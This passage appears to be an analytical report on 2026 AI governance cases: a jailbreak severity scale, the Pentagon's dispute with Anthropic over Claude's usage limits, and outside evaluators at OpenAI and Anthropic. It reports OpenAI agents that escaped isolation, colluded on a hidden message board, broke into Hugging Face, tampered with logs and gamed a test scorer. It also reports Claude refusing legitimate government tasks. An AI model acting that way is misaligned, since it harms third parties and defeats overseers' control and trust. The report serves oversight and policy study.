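| Breadth | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill to use it | Fairly low, because Moussouris described several manual steps |
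| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn the technique | Low while it was confidential, high once people discussed it publicly |

A finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, so on Anthropic's evidence this finding is CJS-0. If a tester showed that the technique also uncovered flaws that weaker models miss, the capability gain score would rise above zero and the other three criteria would count.

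The score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they may not lower it. The scale could give companies and officials a shared vocabulary, and it would have focused the 12 June calls on whether other models could do the same. It would not have settled that question, which took Anthropic days of testing. If the developer also runs the tests that decide the score, officials would still depend on the company they are judging, as California's regulators depended on Cruise's video. CAISI could run the comparison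 itself if it received the details of a jailbreak quickly.

### What Anthropic agreed to share

Anthropic made four commitments to the US government on 30 June:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and notify officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them. It will also send officials its reports on attackers before publication.
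- It will set up teams to work on shared research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for all developers of the most advanced models.

The first promise expands the government's observation rights. The second resembles a reporting duty, but its only time limit is the word "quickly". By comparison, Nolla must tell Utah about a severe reaction to an acne cream within 24 hours.

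The Commerce Department can still pressure Anthropic to keep its commitments. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls because the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

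Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and Sam Altman wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

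None of Anthropic's four commitments covers British testers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to let the UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

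## Claude in US military systems and the dispute over who may restrict it

In March 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude that officials thought were too strict. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In June, the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models because officials thought their safeguards were too weak. A federal court in San Francisco ruled one version of the Pentagon's blacklisting unlawful in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

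### How Claude reached military networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic supplies the models to the department or to one of its main contractors, and military users access them through partner companies' platforms. Other defence contractors have built Claude into products they sell to the government.

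*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the arrangement, based mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

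Anthropic allowed the military to do more with Claude than ordinary customers may. By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the clearance and signed the agreement with both prohibitions in place, and it recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026.

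Claude sometimes refused legitimate government work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the record in the Washington case also describes refusals of requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work.

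### What Anthropic could see, change or switch off

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov the safeguards are much weaker. Software records a risk score for prompts, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts.

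Anthropic therefore could not tell from its own systems whether the military was following the usage policy, and relied on what the military told it. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, could read what Van Rootselaar typed into ChatGPT.

| | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from military users | Cannot see them | Run the systems that process them |
| Tests before deployment | Responds to feedback and requests | Test the model and approve it |
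| A model already in use | Cannot access, alter or shut it down | Can stop using it |
| A new model | Trains it | Decide whether to install it |
| The usage policy | Can insist on it in a contract | Promise to follow it |

A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it the way a phone maker updates a phone. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers then test the replacement with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses.

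Anthropic can restrict the model itself only during training, and any tendency to refuse that Claude learns then remains when it runs on the military's systems. This helps explain why the two courts described Anthropic's power so differently. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court pointed to Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic cannot stop an officer from using Claude's output in an autonomous weapon, but it can train Claude to decline some requests. It is much less clear how often Claude Gov would refuse a real military task.

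### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

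On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The argument became public over the next few weeks, as Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger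 to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies began to comply the same day. On 28 February the NRC, which regulates nuclear reactors, turned down a request to authorise a Claude model.

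### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth used two laws, which differ in whom they cover. Section 3252 of the US military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the federal procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who might deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. Lawfare, a legal publication, identified only one publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

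| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they may do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The main justification for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael approved on 2 March. It warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that this risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later, after Hegseth had formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

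On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the appeals court in Washington. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns.

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial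 losses.

### The San Francisco ruling

By the time Lin gave her final ruling, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Michael had made that claim to the court on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later discussed only the danger of new versions. The government eventually accepted that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

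The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version of Claude. The district court found no articulable basis for this. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move away from Claude, and the Pentagon could test any new model or decline to install it. Judge Lin concluded that section 3252 covers hidden attacks by an adversary, not a supplier's public arguments about its contract.

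Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for two years without raising a security concern. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to answer the accusations before imposing the measures.

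The Pentagon had skipped its own checks as well. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation, but Michael did the assessment instead, while also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures the Pentagon considered, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss any.

The ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. It did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and neither side disputed this.

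### The Washington ruling

Four weeks later, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sided with the Pentagon on section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report, quotes the central finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by its contracts.

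On this reading, a company can "manipulate" a product by openly designing it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail. The court also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract terms rather than the company's public advocacy.

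Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" falls outside the risks this law covers and cannot justify a blacklisting. PJ Media reports that she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary says she argued that Anthropic fit the legal definition, but this must be an error, because her own words reject that view.

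The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government or stop defence contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

### Whether both rulings can stand

The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling. That is reasonable as far as the wording of the two laws goes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic was one. Section 4713 covers any person, so the majority did not need to find a bad motive. The two courts also considered different dangers. Lin rejected the theory that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a future model, while the majority relied mainly on limits that Anthropic had announced.

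The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, while the Washington majority found that they were responding to a failed negotiation. The difference may come partly from what each court reviewed, since Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings. But she also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, which arose from the same dispute and was made by the same defence secretary.

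Henderson's reading of "manipulate" seems closer to the word's ordinary meaning. Nearly all software has limits that its maker chose, and few people would call a product manipulated for working as its maker said it would. The majority's reading is narrower than it first appears, because it covers only tasks the Pentagon believes its contract allows, but it still lets the Pentagon turn a contract disagreement into a security finding against the other party. The majority's stronger argument is the practical one that a failed operation does the same damage whether the supplier behind the failure was hostile or conscientious.

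On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to the legal news service Law360 (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for this prediction, since appeals courts deny most rehearing requests.

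The San Francisco ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. Its earlier appeal against Lin's temporary order had been on hold while both sides waited for the decision in Washington.

### A refusal in the middle of an operation

A commander who plans around Claude needs to know that it will do the work, so the Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on.

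According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. This was more flexible than a flat prohibition, but an officer with minutes to act could hardly wait for the company to answer.

Testing reduces the risk of an unexpected refusal but does not eliminate it. If Claude refused one legitimate task in 1,000, a test with 1,000 representative prompts would have a 63% chance of revealing a refusal, and one with 3,000 would have a 95% chance. No test covers situations its designers did not imagine, and a hidden trigger that responds only to a particular phrase could go undetected through any number of ordinary prompts.

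At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks would apply equally to any supplier's model, including one from a company that had accepted the Pentagon's clause. Signing an "all lawful uses" contract does not retrain the model, so Claude could still refuse a task that the contract allowed. The government also told Lin's court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said.

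A second model from another company would protect an operation better than the clause would. The two models would still sometimes refuse the same task, because developers train their models on similar material and teach them to avoid similar harms. The Pentagon could measure how often this happens by giving both models the same test prompts.

### The military as its own monitor

One argument for Anthropic's limits is that, without them, the Pentagon would mostly oversee its own use of Claude. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers decide which uses are lawful, its officers carry them out, and its own systems and contractors hold the records. Courts and congressional committees can examine some of this, but usually much later and only if they find out about it.

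Anthropic's limits did less to fill this gap than those arguing about a "veto" suggested. The company could not see the military's prompts, so it was unlikely to discover a breach unless somebody told it. A written prohibition still gives a contractor's staff a reason to refuse an improper request, and it gives Anthropic grounds to complain if a breach comes to light. But it is a weak intervention right because it depends on information held by the party it restricts.

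The Pentagon can also easily avoid one company's limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If a company's refusal sends the work to a competitor without the same limits, it does more to uphold the company's principles than to protect the people under surveillance.

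The Pentagon says it has no interest in either prohibited use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice, and the dispute was mostly over who gets to set them. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such limits "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate terms to public institutions. The essay says use restrictions are common and generally legal, but argues against letting companies settle basic questions of privacy and national security. It also says that seven AI companies promised the White House in 2023 to test their models before release, and that most had quietly retreated from their promises by 2025.

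A law would bind every supplier and would stay in force if a company changed its policy. Amodei's argument also supports legislation, since a gap in surveillance law is for legislators to fix. Until they do, a supplier's contract may be the only outside limit on a use the law does not yet address.

Anthropic also had no safe way to find out how the military was using Claude. One of its executives asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear from the court record whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited the question in his memorandum as a reason to consider Anthropic a greater risk. Other suppliers may conclude it is safer not to ask, even when they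 suspect their model is making mistakes.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how little a developer may know about how its model is used. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November, reports that the military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

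It remains unclear who or what was responsible. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Any records of what Claude did would be on systems that Anthropic cannot access. If the model contributed to the mistake, Anthropic would need the Pentagon or a contractor to explain what had gone wrong before it could retrain the model to correct the problem.

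## OpenAI's internal agents and the outside evaluators who examine them

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. OpenAI had not sold these agents to any customer, so regulators had no product to license, recall or block, unlike most of those in the earlier cases. The case still belongs with the others because the agents were running live and Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. The break-in also helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to let outside evaluators work in their offices, on terms that the companies did much to shape.

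### The break-in

OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards to test how well they could attack software, and it tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

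METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

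The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the investigators, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheated answers. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, long enough for a person to step in if anyone had been watching. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts some 17,600 recovered actions.

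### Who knew, and who could have stopped the agents

OpenAI could have ended the attack at any point by switching off the test, while Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports OpenAI's account that its security team discovered the strange activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on their side, and the two teams then got in touch. It is unclear which team noticed first, or how long OpenAI took to act after its team noticed.

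| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face finds the intruder and tells the public | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, on the agents themselves |
| By 21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own models and tells the public | OpenAI |
| By 29 July | METR and Redwood are working with OpenAI on an outside assessment | OpenAI, which has deactivated the main model |
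| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | OpenAI |
| 30 September | METR's president testifies to the US Senate | Congress, by passing a law |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A court, if it grants an order |

On 16 July, Hugging Face described its attacker as an AI agent. The public learned whose it was five days later, when OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by Cyber Daily that a combination of its models had driven the incident. Until then, other companies could prepare for such an attack but could not ask the only firm able to say whether the agents had been anywhere else. OpenAI had worked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, since the early days of its response, partly to check the effect on third parties (OpenAI, 2026).

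Hugging Face, the victim, had its own evidence, which made this case easier to reconstruct than the Cruise crash. It published a 23-page report in late July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI contributed to the report, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent, but OpenAI could not have hidden the break-in by leaving it out of a briefing.

It is also unclear when any federal agency first heard of the attack, or whether OpenAI told one before its public post. Even an agency that knew on the first day would have had few ways to intervene. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline with an export rule that restricted foreigners' access. OpenAI's research model had no outside users, so a similar order would have applied only to the company's foreign staff.

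The reporting duty in California's SB 53 does not clearly cover the break-in, because deceiving a developer's monitors counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to tamper with logs, but METR found that they rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by people and were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is not the deception the law describes. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, warned the public without having to interpret a legal definition first.

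### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigators were Greenblatt and two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the start of METR's report. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data had gaps.

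OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to those dates. Critics objected that agents had also misbehaved before and after that period. A week of activity was enough to establish what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not whether this was part of a wider pattern, which matters more for anyone deciding whether OpenAI should run such tests.

The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the attack. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deactivated the model and blocked access to it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. Shutting it down was a sensible precaution. But according to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a proper investigation should find out what drove the agents and how training had produced those motives.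 Without the model, the team could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the test with different instructions to see what changed.

Because there was so much to read, the team gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. METR acknowledged that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Most of the analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an attacking agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either agent had done this on purpose.

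If OpenAI's training leaves its models inclined to excuse a certain kind of rule-breaking, an analyst built on one of those models may excuse it too. This is a common-cause failure, whether or not anyone intended it. Using another company's model for part of the work would have been an easy way to check for it.

METR's counts of agents and messages are probably accurate because they require little judgement, although 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained spoofed material. The conclusion about motive is less certain because it depends on interpreting the agents' reasoning, often by using another AI. It still has considerable support, because the agents openly discussed the scoring with one another.

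### What the FTC and California can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has reportedly opened an investigation. During an investigation, the FTC seeks information and can compel a company to hand over documents. It may then drop the matter, sue, or settle in exchange for an order binding the company's future conduct.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As with Grok, Bonta cannot order changes directly and has to persuade a judge, who could impose penalties or require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

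A lawsuit moves slowly, and this one began four months after the attack, but OpenAI does not set its scope. METR saw what OpenAI agreed to show it, which covered one week in July. California's lawyers can demand records about all 80 incidents, and if OpenAI objects, a judge decides. The lawyers will probably understand the records less well than METR would, so METR's report may help them decide what to request.

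### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

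Anthropic announced its terms first. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works for other companies and details could leak. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

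Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

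Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier, so it would need Anthropic's permission to publish a conclusion that the chapter was badly wrong.

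Even so, METR's terms are clearly better than earlier ones. Over three weeks from 21 July, METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the evaluators could not disclose on their own whether OpenAI had redacted anything, and that they had not verified the fixes.

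### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on the day California sued. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a separate task. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors | Six people for four months, with chosen models, records and staff |
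| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site, with approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, can also reward cheating that the grader doesn't detect. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

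Apollo's terms are public in the most detail. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain redactions as essential to the pilot.

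The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that somebody turned off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes it hardest to publish facts that nobody wrote down, which are the ones engineers are most useful for.

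OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee therefore can't raise a concern quietly through Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

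Employees may have become more cautious anyway. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this characterisation, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared. Staff can at least see from the approved list, which OpenAI drew up, whom they may safely talk to.

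thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues. In a statement to NPR, whose story Boise State Public Radio carried, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the list.

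A narrow scope helps an assessor by giving it a definite question to answer. Transluce may learn more in six weeks about whether OpenAI's deception tests work than a team with a vaguer brief would learn in six months. But four narrow scopes can leave gaps, and the assessors did not set the scopes themselves. No one on the list is assigned to look for problems outside all four.

### Who pays, and who can stop a test

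METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI supplied the AI that the team used, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR can afford this because it raises money elsewhere, and in August it reported securing commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

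Other evaluators may find that harder to meet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Donations can keep a few nonprofits going, but an evaluator that relies on fees from two or three AI companies risks losing much of its income if it offends one of them.

Evaluators can also depend on a company for access, not just money. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that loses access can do little further evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare them as INPO compares reactors, but a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about both.

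The announced terms give evaluators access and the right to publish, but no right to halt a training run, shut down an agent or withdraw a model. If METR's team at Anthropic saw agents attacking another company, it could warn Anthropic's staff but would depend on them to act.

The rules for telling a government are less clear. Amodei's September pledge gave evaluators the task of reporting incidents, but the passage did not name a recipient. Officials can read whatever METR publishes, and METR's president has testified to the Senate. However, publication takes weeks, and an evaluator bound by confidentiality might hesitate to call an agency about something it saw that morning. A clause allowing evaluators to report an imminent danger to a named official within 24 hours would place little burden on a company in normal times. It would also spare evaluators from having to ask a lawyer during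 an emergency whether they may make the report.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other things, whether the company's own models could cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, and considers severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. It expects its safeguards to limit much of the damage if these judgements are wrong.

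Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, and less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

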